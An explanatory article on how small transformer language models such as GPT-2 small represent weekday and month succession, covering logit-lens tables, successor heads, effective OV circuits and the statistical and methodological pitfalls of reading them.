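# Testing small transformer language models for calendar succession and cyclic arithmetic

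## What is being tested, and the parts of a transformer it involves

A language model is a program that scores every possible next piece of a text. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its scores fit a large body of text. Nobody writes down the rules that the weights come to hold. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover these rules from the weights and from the activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it runs.

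Calendar words have become one of the field's test cases. Gould, Ho and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the prompt "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and the same prompt for each of the other six days. The model completed all seven correctly, but this doesn't show how it arrived at the answers. The weights might encode a list of pairs, a ring of seven days, or a method of addition that works for any number of days ahead, any of which would give "Tuesday" after "Monday".

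### Three questions behind one right answer

Succession is the step from each item in an ordered sequence to the next, from i to i + 1. Here the days run from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6. A succession test checks whether a part of the model, given Monday for example, favours Tuesday over the other days. For Monday through Saturday, a plain list of the days is enough to pass.

Sunday is different because it is day 6, and no day has the number 7. Sunday leads back to Monday only if the order closes into a cycle. One prompt in seven tests this for days, and one in twelve for months (December to January). A mechanism that has learned the order but not the return to the start therefore still gets 86% of the days and 92% of the months right. In larger test sets, this failure can have almost no effect on the overall score. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) measured succession on numbers,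 number words, ordinals, letters, days, months and the short forms of days and months. Its list has 294 items before spelling variants, and only four of them wrap around: Sunday, Sun, December and Dec.

Modular arithmetic is addition that wraps around after a fixed number of steps, 7 for days and 12 for months. If Monday is numbered 0, Saturday is 5. Three days after Saturday is 5 + 3 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 (8 mod 7 = 1), so the day is Tuesday. Seven starting days and seven offsets, from zero to six, give 49 such sums, 21 of which pass the end of the week. "Tomorrow" prompts cover the seven sums with an offset of one.

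A mechanism that maps each day to the next, including Sunday to Monday, therefore covers only 7 of the 49 sums. Applying it three times would lead from Saturday to Tuesday, but a transformer runs each of its parts only once at each position when it predicts a token. Getting all 49 sums right would not show that a model has learned a method of addition either, because 49 facts are few enough to memorise.

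### One prompt through the model

GPT-2 small works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The prompt about Monday becomes eight tokens: a marker for the beginning of the text, then "If", " today", " is", " Monday", the comma, " tomorrow" and " is". Counting from zero, " Monday" is at position 4.

The leading spaces matter because tokenisers usually merge a space into the word that follows it, so " Monday" and "Monday" are different tokens with different vectors. A less common word may split into several tokens when the space is missing. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is a single token, and "Ralph", which becomes "R" and "alph". Calendar words can be split too. In a table of top predictions from Pythia-1.4B, a larger open model,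 Gould and colleagues list the fragments "Wedne", "Septem", "Novem" and "Decem". In scoring, the correct completion of the Monday prompt is " Tuesday" with its space. One stripped-down version of GPT-2 small that Gould and colleagues tried failed on this prompt because it predicted "Tuesday" without the space.

An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a model of this size, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. In each of the twelve layers that follow, a set of attention heads and then an MLP (a small feedforward network) read the current value of the stream and add their results to it. Nothing overwrites the stream, although a later part can cancel what an earlier part wrote by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues made this additive description central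 to their account in 2021, and it is still a standard description. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives it as the reason researchers can study single heads and MLPs without interpreting the whole network at once.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream by subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their spread and applying a learned rescaling. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the normalised stream is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between logits. If " Tuesday" has a logit one unit above " Wednesday", it is about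 2.7 times as probable.

The value of the stream at the last position, where the prediction happens, is thus a plain sum:

final stream = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) extends the sum to the logits. Because multiplying by the unembedding matrix is linear, the logit of " Tuesday" also splits into one contribution per head and per MLP. This makes it possible to measure how a single head or MLP affects the logits of the tokens for the seven days.

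The split is not quite exact, because the final normalisation divides by a spread that depends on everything in the stream, so the size of one head's contribution depends on what all the others wrote. Researchers usually treat the spread as a constant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, left the scaling out of one such analysis of GPT-2 small, after finding that the approximations they tried were complicated and led to similar plots. A head's direct contribution also excludes its indirect effects, which arise when later layers read and transform what it wrote.

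### Where a head reads and what it writes

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. The prompt ends in " is", which on its own doesn't indicate which day comes next, so some head has to carry information about Monday from position 4 towards the end.

A head does this with two separable sets of weights. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head reads from. It compares the current position with itself and every earlier one and produces attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head writes, given the token it reads, by transforming the vector at each of those positions. The head adds the average of the transformed vectors, weighted by attention, to the stream at the current position. A head may therefore turn Monday into Tuesday without error but still be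 of little use in a prompt where it gives most of its attention to another token.

For a model with one layer and no MLPs, both parts reduce to grids with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) still uses that form. Elhage and colleagues read the grids as a collection of three-token rules, each with a source token, a later token and a predicted token. "Monday … is Tuesday" would be such a rule. Seven of these rules make up a memorised list, which includes the return from Sunday to Monday without any extra mechanism.

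However, because the two parts are separate, a head in the one-layer models that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". What the head writes depends only on the source token, "keep".

The same limitation applies to modular arithmetic. Suppose that a head reads the day from one token and the offset from another, with fixed attention weights. Its contribution to the logit of any answer is then the sum of a number that depends on the day and a number that depends on the offset. Across all 49 combinations of day and offset, the head's total contribution to the right answer equals its total contribution to the answer one day too late, because in both totals each day and each offset is paired with each answer exactly once. The head therefore cannot favor the right answer over the later one in every case.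 Succession doesn't have this problem because its offset is always one. General modular addition needs a step where the day and offset interact, which must come from something else in the transformer, such as an MLP or attention weights that depend on the tokens.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron, and each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

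### Components, circuits and ablation

In these tests, a component is one attention head, one MLP layer or one neuron. Researchers name heads by layer and number, counting from zero. Head 9.1, which matters most for days of the week, is head 1 of layer 9.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. The best-known example in GPT-2 small comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and later stop at "John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. One class detects the repeated name, another steers attention away from it, and a third copies the other name.

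Ablating a component means replacing its output, for instance with zeros or an average over other inputs, and seeing how the model's answer changes. This tests whether the rest of the model depends on the component, while reading its contribution to the logits shows only what the component outputs.

### Two meanings of "probe"

The word "probe" covers two procedures in this literature, and they support different conclusions.

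One method, the logit lens, converts activations to logits by multiplying the residual stream at some layer, or the output of a single head, by the model's own unembedding matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed it in 2020. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as pseudo-logits, the prediction that would follow if the later layers added nothing. A variant, the tuned lens, first applies a learned correction for each layer. The plain logit lens involves no training, so any pattern in a table of day logits comes from the model's weights. But it can miss information in the stream that doesn't directly raise the logits of particular words.

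The other procedure trains a classifier on activations. A researcher collects vectors from many prompts, labels each with a property such as the number of the day, and fits a separate small model to predict the label. High accuracy means that the vectors contain the information in a form the classifier can extract. Ferrando and colleagues stress that it does not show that the model uses this information, and that the classifier may have learned the task itself. One safeguard is to shuffle the labels and check that accuracy falls sharply. The risk is especially high with calendar words, because a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling of seven vectors in a space of several hundred dimensions, even a random one. A perfect score on the seven days used for training is therefore not evidence that the vectors encode the property, and the classifier has to succeed on words or prompts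 it was not trained on.

### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons and heads are often poor units of analysis because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations in more legible units. It approximates an activation vector as

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where the d's are fixed directions, called features, b is a constant vector, and the f's are strengths that are never negative. There are more features than dimensions. Training penalises both the squared error of the approximation and the sum of the strengths, which leaves only a few features active on any one input.

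Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on attention layers. One feature responds to text such as "suspects, aged 16 to" and makes the model more likely to predict "17", an example of numerical succession. The autoencoders' reconstructions of a layer's output always lose some information. In GPT-2 small, they recovered between 76% and 99% of the prediction quality lost when that output is set to zero, depending on the layer.

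### Why a small model, and why the calendar

Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) by hand, using the ten features most strongly tied to each head. They estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so a head that increments days may do something quite different in other text. They acknowledge that the survey is rough, because ten features are few, appearing to have a single role is only weak evidence that a head has just one, and the method misses functions that several heads perform together. Their list of notable heads, which they don't claim is complete, links succession to head 1.5 and omits head 9.1.

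GPT-2 small is far less capable than current systems, but researchers still use it as a test model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the task with the two names, partly because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score. Findings about succession may also carry over to bigger models, since Gould and colleagues found heads that increment tokens in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

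Days and months are useful for testing because the answers are short, mostly one token each. Both sequences are closed and have an agreed order, so the right answer to every question is known in advance. The sequences are also short, so the relevant part of a head's OV grid is small. The full grid has a row and a column for each of about 50,000 tokens, or about 2.5 billion entries, while the part for days has 49.

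A grid this small leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, which can make a model look better than it is. On the task with the two names, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%. Similarly, a head may rank " Tuesday" above the other six days but rank an unrelated word even higher.

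## Making a logit table for one component while the model runs

The whole model produces the seven correct answers. A researcher can find out what a single head or MLP contributes to them by recording the vector it writes while the model processes a prompt, then converting that vector alone into scores for the seven days. Gould, Ho and colleagues (2023) applied this method to every attention head in the model in *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*.

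### From seven prompts to 49 numbers

The first step is to check the model's answers. If the model got the Thursday prompt wrong, a head's scores on that prompt would describe part of a mistake.

The researcher then picks a component and records its output at the last position, the " is" after " tomorrow", where the model makes its prediction. In GPT-2 small this gives one vector of 768 numbers per prompt. Applying the model's unembedding step to the vector gives a logit for every token, and the researcher keeps seven of them, for " Monday" to " Sunday" with their leading spaces. Seven prompts with seven logits each make a 7 by 7 table, with entries

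T(i, j) = u_j · N(c_i)

where c_i is the component's output when the prompt contains day i, N is the final normalisation, and u_j is the unembedding vector of day j.

Gould and colleagues call this conversion the "logit lens" for both layers and heads. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "logit lens" only for the residual stream as a whole and "direct logit attribution" for the output of a single layer or head.

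The lens and direct logit attribution can give different numbers because they handle normalisation differently. Gould and colleagues include normalisation in the unembedding step, so they divide a head's output by the spread of that output alone. The running model divides by the spread of the full stream, which is usually much larger. Two heads that write in the same direction therefore get almost the same logits from the lens, even if one writes a hundred times more strongly. A probability of 0.6 obtained this way reflects the direction in which a head writes, but gives little indication of how far the head moves the model's answer. Direct logit attribution usually divides by the spread of the full stream, which preserves the difference in size.

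### Two ways to normalise the table

Raw tables from different components are hard to compare because their logits lie in different ranges. Gould and colleagues subtract the mean of a table's 49 entries from each entry, then divide by the standard deviation of those entries. This puts all the tables on one scale without changing the order of the entries, so the same day still has the highest value in each row.

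This step also removes some information. A table whose differences are a hundred times smaller looks identical afterwards. So does a table with ten points added to every day, even though a component that adds those points strongly favours days over other words. This matters for head 8.1, which Gould and colleagues found to be good at predicting days but not necessarily the correct day.

A different correction subtracts each output day's average from the entries for that day:

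C(i, j) = T(i, j) − (average of T(1, j), …, T(7, j))

This removes a constant preference for one day, which the overall mean and standard deviation leave in place. Such preferences are likely for three reasons. McCormick (2025), drawing on a notebook by Neel Nanda, describes a built-in bias in GPT-2 for or against every token, most positive for frequent words such as "the" and most negative for rare tokens and word fragments. GPT-2's final normalisation also adds a fixed vector, which contributes to each token's logit even if the component writes nothing. Finally, head 9.1 gives only about a fifth of its attention to the day. Most of the rest goes to the marker at the start of the text, which is the same in all seven prompts, so what the head writes from there is nearly the same in every row.

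Subtracting the averages makes it easier to see how the output depends on the day in the prompt. But the model adds up the uncorrected logits, so a head that always favours Friday still pushes the answer towards Friday. Both versions are useful, as long as the researcher says which one a score comes from.

### Reading an invented table

The numbers below are invented. Each row is the day in the prompt, each column is a day that the component scores, and the score for the day after the one in the prompt is in bold.

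| Day in prompt | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3 | **4** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | **4** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 1 | 2 | **4** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | **8** | 1 | 0 |
| Friday | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | **4** | 0 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | **4** |
| Sunday | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

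The main diagonal, from top left to bottom right, contains each day's score for itself, so high values there indicate copying. High values one cell to the right of the diagonal indicate succession. Six of the seven succession cells lie along that line, and the seventh, from Sunday to Monday, is in the bottom left corner. A memorised order that doesn't return to the start would produce high scores along the line and a low score in the corner.

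A simple score is the share of rows in which the next day has the highest entry. Here only the Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday rows pass, so the score is 3 out of 7. Friday has the highest entry in the other four. Standardising the whole table doesn't change this. The mean is 1.57 and the standard deviation is 2.01, so in Monday's row the entry for Tuesday becomes 1.21 and the entry for Friday becomes 1.71.

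The average of the Friday column is 5, and the average of every other column is 1. Subtracting these averages gives a different picture:

| Day in prompt | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | **3** | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1 | **3** | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 1 | **3** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Thursday | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | **3** | 0 | −1 |
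| Friday | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | **3** | −1 |
| Saturday | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | **3** |
| Sunday | **0** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The score is now 6 out of 7. The main diagonal averages 1.4, the next-day cells average 2.6, and the remaining 35 cells average −0.8. The component promotes the next day and, more weakly, the input day. It fails only on Sunday, where it favours Sunday itself. A search that ranked components by their raw scores would probably have missed it.

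Papers differ in how they lay out these tables. Gould and colleagues describe the succession cells of head 9.1 as the diagonal below the main one. Their columns therefore hold the day in the prompt, and their Sunday-to-Monday cell is at the top right. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, made similar tables with years instead of days and put the input on the vertical axis. Anyone who confuses the two layouts will mistake a head that steps forward for one that steps back. Checking one labelled cell, such as the score for Tuesday when the prompt says Monday, prevents this mistake.

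A single neuron's table can't show succession because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, the neuron's activation changes the scale of the resulting scores but not their shape. Ignoring normalisation, one day scores highest in every row with a positive activation and another in every row with a negative one, so the table can be right for at most two of the seven days. A sum of neurons doesn't have this limit. In the study of years, which used prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", no single neuron favoured all the years after the starting year, but the sum of the ten most important neurons in MLP 10 roughly did.

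### Heads that copy and the head that moves forward

Gould and colleagues searched all 144 heads for any that rank the correct day above the other six on every prompt, and found only head 9.1. Its table therefore wraps from Sunday to Monday, unlike the invented one. The comparison used uncorrected logits, so any constant preference the head has for particular days is too weak to change the top-ranked day in any row.

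Several other heads copy. The lens gives the following average probabilities for the day in the prompt, from each head's output alone:

| Head | Mean probability of the day in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.808 |
| 10.3 | 0.587 |
| 8.1 | 0.549 |
| 7.10 | 0.408 |

Head 10.3's top token is the day in the prompt for six of the seven prompts. For the Tuesday prompt, it is the correct answer, Wednesday. Ablating 10.3 also considerably worsens the model's answers, which is one reason the study discusses it more than 6.9, even though 6.9 copies more strongly by this measure.

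The lens also works on the residual stream between layers. At the end of layer 8, the day in the prompt ranks above the other days. At the end of layer 9, the next day leads on every prompt except Monday's. The next day's probability is highest after layer 10 and falls in layer 11, the last layer.

Part of the change in layer 9 happens at its MLP. Gould and colleagues made one day table from the stream just before MLP 9 adds its output and another just after. In the second table, weight has moved from the copying diagonal to the next-day cells, and no other MLP raises the probability of the correct day as much when it adds its output. They suggest that MLP 9 mainly lowers the score of the day in the prompt, a score that the copying heads have raised too far.

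Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, interpret a similar observation differently. They tested GPT-2 small on longer sequences, such as people born in February, March and April. For most of these sequences, the lens shows the correct next item only after MLP 9. They conclude that MLP 9 is mainly responsible for finding that item, while head 9.1 may only boost the answer or act as a backup.

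Tables standardised by their overall mean can't distinguish between these accounts. If MLP 9 only lowered the seven copying cells by 7 points each, the mean of the 49 cells would fall by one point, and every other cell, including those for the next day, would rise by one point relative to the mean. The order of events doesn't distinguish between them either, because head 9.1 writes before MLP 9 in the same layer, and the next day may already have a high score that becomes visible once the day in the prompt drops below it. Comparing the raw logits with those of words unrelated to the calendar could show whether the next day gains or the day in the prompt loses.

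The results for months are weaker. When Gould and colleagues ran the same search on prompts for the twelve months, no head ranked the correct month above the others every time. When they allowed one error, the search returned only head 9.1. A head that missed only the step from December to January would also score 11 out of 12, so the score alone doesn't show that head 9.1 treats the months as a cycle.

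### How often a head would pass by chance

A search through 144 heads will turn up some that look good by accident. Suppose that the top day in each row were random, with all seven days equally likely and the rows independent. The chance of getting at least four rows right would be

(35 × 6³ + 21 × 6² + 7 × 6 + 1) / 7⁷ = 8,359 / 823,543 ≈ 1.0%

where the four terms count the ways to get exactly four, five, six and seven rows right. Among 144 such heads, one or two would reach four. A head with four correct rows is therefore weak evidence for succession if someone found it by looking through the whole model.

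The odds of getting all seven right are 1 in 823,543 for one head and about 1 in 5,700 for at least one head among 144. For months, the odds of getting at least 11 out of 12 right are about 1 in 67 billion for one head.

These odds may overstate how exceptional head 9.1 is, because the rows of a real table are not independent. The same weights produce every row, from prompts that differ by one word. A head that always favours the same day gets exactly one row right, and a perfect copying head gets none. If a head ranks each day first in exactly one row, in random order, the odds of getting all seven rows right improve to 1 in 5,040.

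The odds change far more for a head that favours days close to the one in the prompt. Adjacent days plausibly have similar vectors, so such heads could exist without any mechanism for stepping forward. If the day before and the day after are equally likely to have the highest logit in each row, half of these heads will get at least four rows right, and 1 in 128 will get all seven. A model with 144 such heads would contain, on average, about one that looks like a perfect "successor" by chance.

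There are only seven days, so testing more days can't settle this. The months help because they use different words, and the same head, 9.1, also ranked above the other 143 for months. This result supports 9.1 better than the figure of 1 in 823,543 does, although Gould and colleagues relaxed the criterion after no head met the original one.

### Words outside the seven columns

Gould and colleagues warn that a day table is not enough on its own to judge what a head does, because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. With head 9.1, for example, the correct day is only occasionally among the top three tokens, and the top ten include words that seem unrelated to the task.

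The gap can be larger with months. Lan and colleagues calculated what head 9.1 outputs for "August" from the model's weights, without running the model on a sentence. The top three tokens were the fragment "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". August is the eighth month, so the head seems to have some information about its place in the year, but no month is near the top. This is consistent with the 11 correct rows, because the head can rank the months correctly against each other while scoring ordinal words above all of them. A 12 by 12 table of months leaves out the ordinal words, so it wouldn't show this.

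One remedy is to report the winning token's rank in the full vocabulary. Hanna and colleagues did this for the heads that copy the starting year, and found that the year scored highest among all tokens, not just two-digit years.

Different spellings cause a related problem. Head 9.1 sometimes favours the correct day without its leading space, which the table doesn't count. In Gould and colleagues' reduced version of the model, the answer to the July prompt was " Aug" instead of " August", which they scored as an error. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) handles this for "yes" and "no" by adding the probabilities of each word's versions with and without a leading space and a capital letter.

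The sum has to use probabilities or exponentiated logits, since adding logits would multiply the probabilities. If " Tuesday" and "Tuesday" each have a logit of 2, their combined weight equals that of one token with a logit of about 2.7. That is enough to beat " Wednesday" at 2.5, which neither would do alone. Short forms need more care because some, such as "Mar", "May" and "Sun", can gain weight from meanings unrelated to the calendar.

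### Early layers and indirect effects

The unembedding matrix is trained to turn the vectors that leave the last layer into logits. If we apply it to vectors from earlier layers, we assume that the model already stores information in the same format. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) identifies this assumption as the main weakness of the plain logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, directions can change their meaning from one layer to the next.

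Gould and colleagues treat the lens as a heuristic that becomes less effective in earlier layers, and it failed in one of their own tests. Head 9.1 has to get its information about Monday from the stream at the position of " Monday". When they applied the lens there, just before layer 9, the day was not among the top ten tokens for any prompt. The head's output shows that the information was still present in some other form, so a researcher who relied on the top tokens would wrongly conclude that it had disappeared.

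A clear table can also mislead, because the component may affect the answer mostly through later layers. In the study of years, the table for MLP 8 has a diagonal but none of the greater-than pattern that MLPs 9 and 10 show. The table covers only MLP 8's direct contribution to the logits. When Hanna and colleagues replaced that contribution with one from a different input, performance fell by 14%. Replacing what MLP 8 passes to the later MLPs caused a drop of 39%.

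*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) turns this into a general objection. If a component acts mainly through another head, its output should pass through that head's OV matrix before the unembedding matrix. Otherwise, the researcher reads a side effect and reaches an "illusory" interpretation. The paper adds that many studies still skip this step and justify doing so only by the plausibility of the results. It also notes that many components matter because they influence where a later head attends, which no table of output words can show. Something similar happens on the day prompts, where the top token in the stream after layers 8 and 9 is " tomorrow" on six of the seven prompts. Gould and colleagues found that strengthening or weakening this token changes how much head 9.1 attends to the day, although the token looks like a poor guess at the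 answer.

Later components can also remove what an earlier one wrote. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) studies this erasure in a four-layer model and argues that the contributions of the earlier and later components largely cancel in the final logits. A table for the earlier component alone would then show a strong effect on certain words, even though that effect is mostly cancelled in the output. The risk is smaller for head 9.1 than for head 6.9, because fewer layers follow it.

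These objections are weaker for the heads in layers 9 and 10 than for those in the early layers, because few layers remain for them to act through. They still apply to ranking components by their individual scores and treating the top few as the mechanism. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tested such a ranking in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. It replaced each component on its own, measured the change in the logits, then restored the components in order of their effect. Restoring the first 50 did not improve performance, and the model needed almost all the components to recover. The ranking came from replacing components rather than reading their output words, and the model was of a different kind, so the result doesn't count directly against the day tables. It does mean that a high rank among the 144 heads is only a reason to test a head further.

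## Making a logit table from the weights alone

A logit table recorded while the model runs describes a head's behavior in one particular sentence. With other wording, the head might attend to different tokens and produce a different table. But its weights are the same in every sentence, and each token always starts from the same embedding. A researcher can multiply these numbers to find what the head would output if it attended only to a given day, which gives a logit table without any prompts.

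### The effective OV circuit

In a one-layer model without MLPs, the product

W_U W_OV W_E

gives the head's full OV grid. W_E is the embedding matrix, W_OV is the product of the head's two output-value matrices, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. They apply from right to left. Each column of the result belongs to an input token and each row to an output token, so the score for Tuesday after Monday is in the Monday column and the Tuesday row.

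In a deeper model, a head such as 9.1 reads the embedding of " Monday" plus everything the nine earlier layers have added at that position, and training shaped its weights to work on that sum rather than on the embedding alone. Of the earlier layers' components, the first MLP seems to matter most. Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, studied ordered sequences in an 18-layer model at Anthropic and noticed that a token's representation changes sharply between the embedding and the output of the first MLP. There is an extra reason to expect such a change in GPT-2, which uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The input vector for " Monday" is therefore also the vector used to score " Monday" as a prediction, and the first MLP can give the word a separate input vector.

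Gould and colleagues therefore pass each embedding through the first MLP before it reaches the head:

W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

This path is the effective OV circuit. MLP_0 is a nonlinear function rather than a matrix, so it acts on each column of W_E separately.

The simpler product, which leaves out the first MLP, can also find useful heads. In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) use it to look for heads that implement any of 20 relations, including the one from a year to the next. When they removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for this relation from Pythia-12B, the model's accuracy at naming the following year fell from 92% to zero. Removing the same number of random heads left it at 87%. So for years in a large model, the bare embeddings are enough to identify the relevant heads. Elhelo and Geva found fewer interpretable heads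 in the early layers, and suggest that those layers may not yet work in terms of output words.

### One column, for "Monday"

For head 9.1 of GPT-2 small, the calculation for " Monday" has four steps:

1. The embedding matrix supplies the column for " Monday", which contains 768 numbers.
2. The first MLP normalises this vector, turns it into 3,072 neuron activations, and turns those back into 768 numbers.
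3. The head's value matrix reduces the 768 numbers to 64, and its output matrix expands the 64 to 768 again.
4. The unembedding matrix turns the result into logits, of which the researcher keeps the seven for the days.

If " Tuesday" has the highest of the seven logits, the head passes the test for Monday. Repeating the calculation for the other six days completes the table.

In the third step, the head can pass on at most 64 numbers about any token. Seven days fit easily within that limit, so the head could still use a memorised list rather than anything more regular. Hundreds of ordered items would put more pressure on it to reuse the same numbers across sequences.

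The formula leaves out parts of the running model. In GPT-2, the first MLP also receives the position vector and the output of the first layer's attention heads. The formula also drops the embedding, which remains in the residual stream alongside the MLP's output. Pythia is closer to the formula because it adds no position vector to the stream, and the attention heads and MLP in each layer get the same input in parallel.

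The normalisation before the head matters less, because dividing the head's input by its spread changes the scale of a column but not which day has the highest logit. Bias terms, constants that the head adds to its output, can change which day that is, because they raise or lower a given day's logit by the same amount in every column. Elhelo and Geva list the missing bias terms as a limitation of their method.

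### The successor score

The successor score is the share of tokens for which the head's highest logit within the sequence belongs to the next item. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if its score is above one half. They use eight sequences:

| Sequence | Range | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 1 to 200 | 200 |
| Number words | one to twenty | 20 |
| Ordinals | first to tenth | 10 |
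| Letters | A to Z | 26 |
| Days | Monday to Sunday | 7 |
| Short days | Mon to Sun | 7 |
| Months | January to December | 12 |
| Short months | Jan to Dec | 12 |

Monday counts as the successor of Sunday, and January as the successor of December.

Counting each item once, numerals make up 68% of this list, and days and months in both forms make up 13%. A head could therefore qualify as a successor head by incrementing only numerals, but not by handling only days and months, even if it did so perfectly. The overall score can't establish that a head maps each day to the next, so a study of the calendar has to report the days and months separately.

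Picking items at random from the right sequence would give the correct answer for just under 3% of the items, far below the threshold of one half. A score above the threshold is therefore unlikely to be just the luckiest result among many heads, which would be a real risk if the test used only the seven days.

A high score could also occur if the first MLP turned Monday into Tuesday by itself and the head only passed the result along. To check this, Gould and colleagues removed the head from the path and unembedded the output of the first MLP directly, as W_U MLP_0(W_E). The score was below 1%, which is worse than chance, possibly because this path favours the input item itself.

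This control rules out the simplest version of the alternative, in which the successor can already be decoded with the unembedding matrix before the head runs. The first MLP could still prepare the answer in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't pick up until the head's matrices convert it. The control supports the claim that the path needs the head to produce the next item, but not the stronger claim that the head computes it alone.

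Roman numerals, which are not among the eight sequences, show another limit of weight tables. The token " V" can be a letter, followed by " W", or the number five, followed by " VI". In a sentence, the surrounding words usually make clear which is meant, and earlier layers can add that information to the residual stream. But the weight table has only one column for " V", so only one of the two successors can have the highest score in it.

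### Successor heads across models and during training

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They traced the heads' behaviour in different models to similar features, including a set of "mod 10" features for numbers.

In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 has eight times the successor score of the next head. Since no score can exceed 100%, the second head's score is at most 12.5%. In this model, at least, a researcher could not have picked head 12.0 as the luckiest of several heads with similar scores.

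GPT-2 Large has no successor head, although much smaller models do. It may still be able to continue a sequence. Two heads with scores of 45%, each good at different sequences, could together cover most of the list without either counting as a successor head. MLPs could also compute the next item, and the score doesn't measure them.

The central head of GPT-2 small, head 9.1, qualifies at least on numerals. Lan and colleagues report that it has a successor score of 87.37% on the numerals from 1 to 97. In earlier tests with prompts, this head ranked the right day first for all seven days, so the score extends the evidence to a sequence with very different tokens. It doesn't test the step from Sunday back to Monday, because numerals don't wrap around.

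In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied when such heads appear. The Pythia models suit this because their developers published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, covering training on 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues used an automated method to find the circuits for several tasks, including the one in which a war's end year must be later than its start year. They then measured how strongly the heads in these circuits behaved as successor heads.

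Successor heads emerged after a similar number of tokens in models of different sizes, around when the models learned the task involving years. This was soon after about 2 billion tokens, or less than 1% of training. Tigges and colleagues scaled each model's curve separately, so the curves can be compared for timing but not for strength.

The successor role can also move from one head to another. In Pythia-160m, head 5.9 is the main successor head for much of training but loses this behaviour towards the end, just as head 11.0 gains more of it. The model's performance on the task with the years stays stable. Across models, total successor behaviour eventually declines while performance does not, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may be doing the job with a larger effect on the logits. A weight table therefore describes a head at one checkpoint and may change with more training.

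### The bias towards later items

A successor head also favours later items over earlier ones. Given "5", it scores "6" highest, but it also tends to give "7" and "8" higher logits than "3" and "4". Gould and colleagues call this the greater-than bias. Ameisen and Batson observed something similar in their model, where earlier items of the same sequence almost always received negative scores. The bias is useful in the task with the years, where any later year is a correct answer.

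The bias against earlier days lowers the logit of the right answer when the input is Sunday, because Monday is first in the list. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of the next day and subtracts 4 from every day that comes earlier in the week than the input. For inputs from Monday to Saturday, the next day gets 3 and no other day gets more than 0. For Sunday, Monday gets 3 − 4 = −1 while Sunday gets 0, the highest value, so the head is right on six days out of seven.

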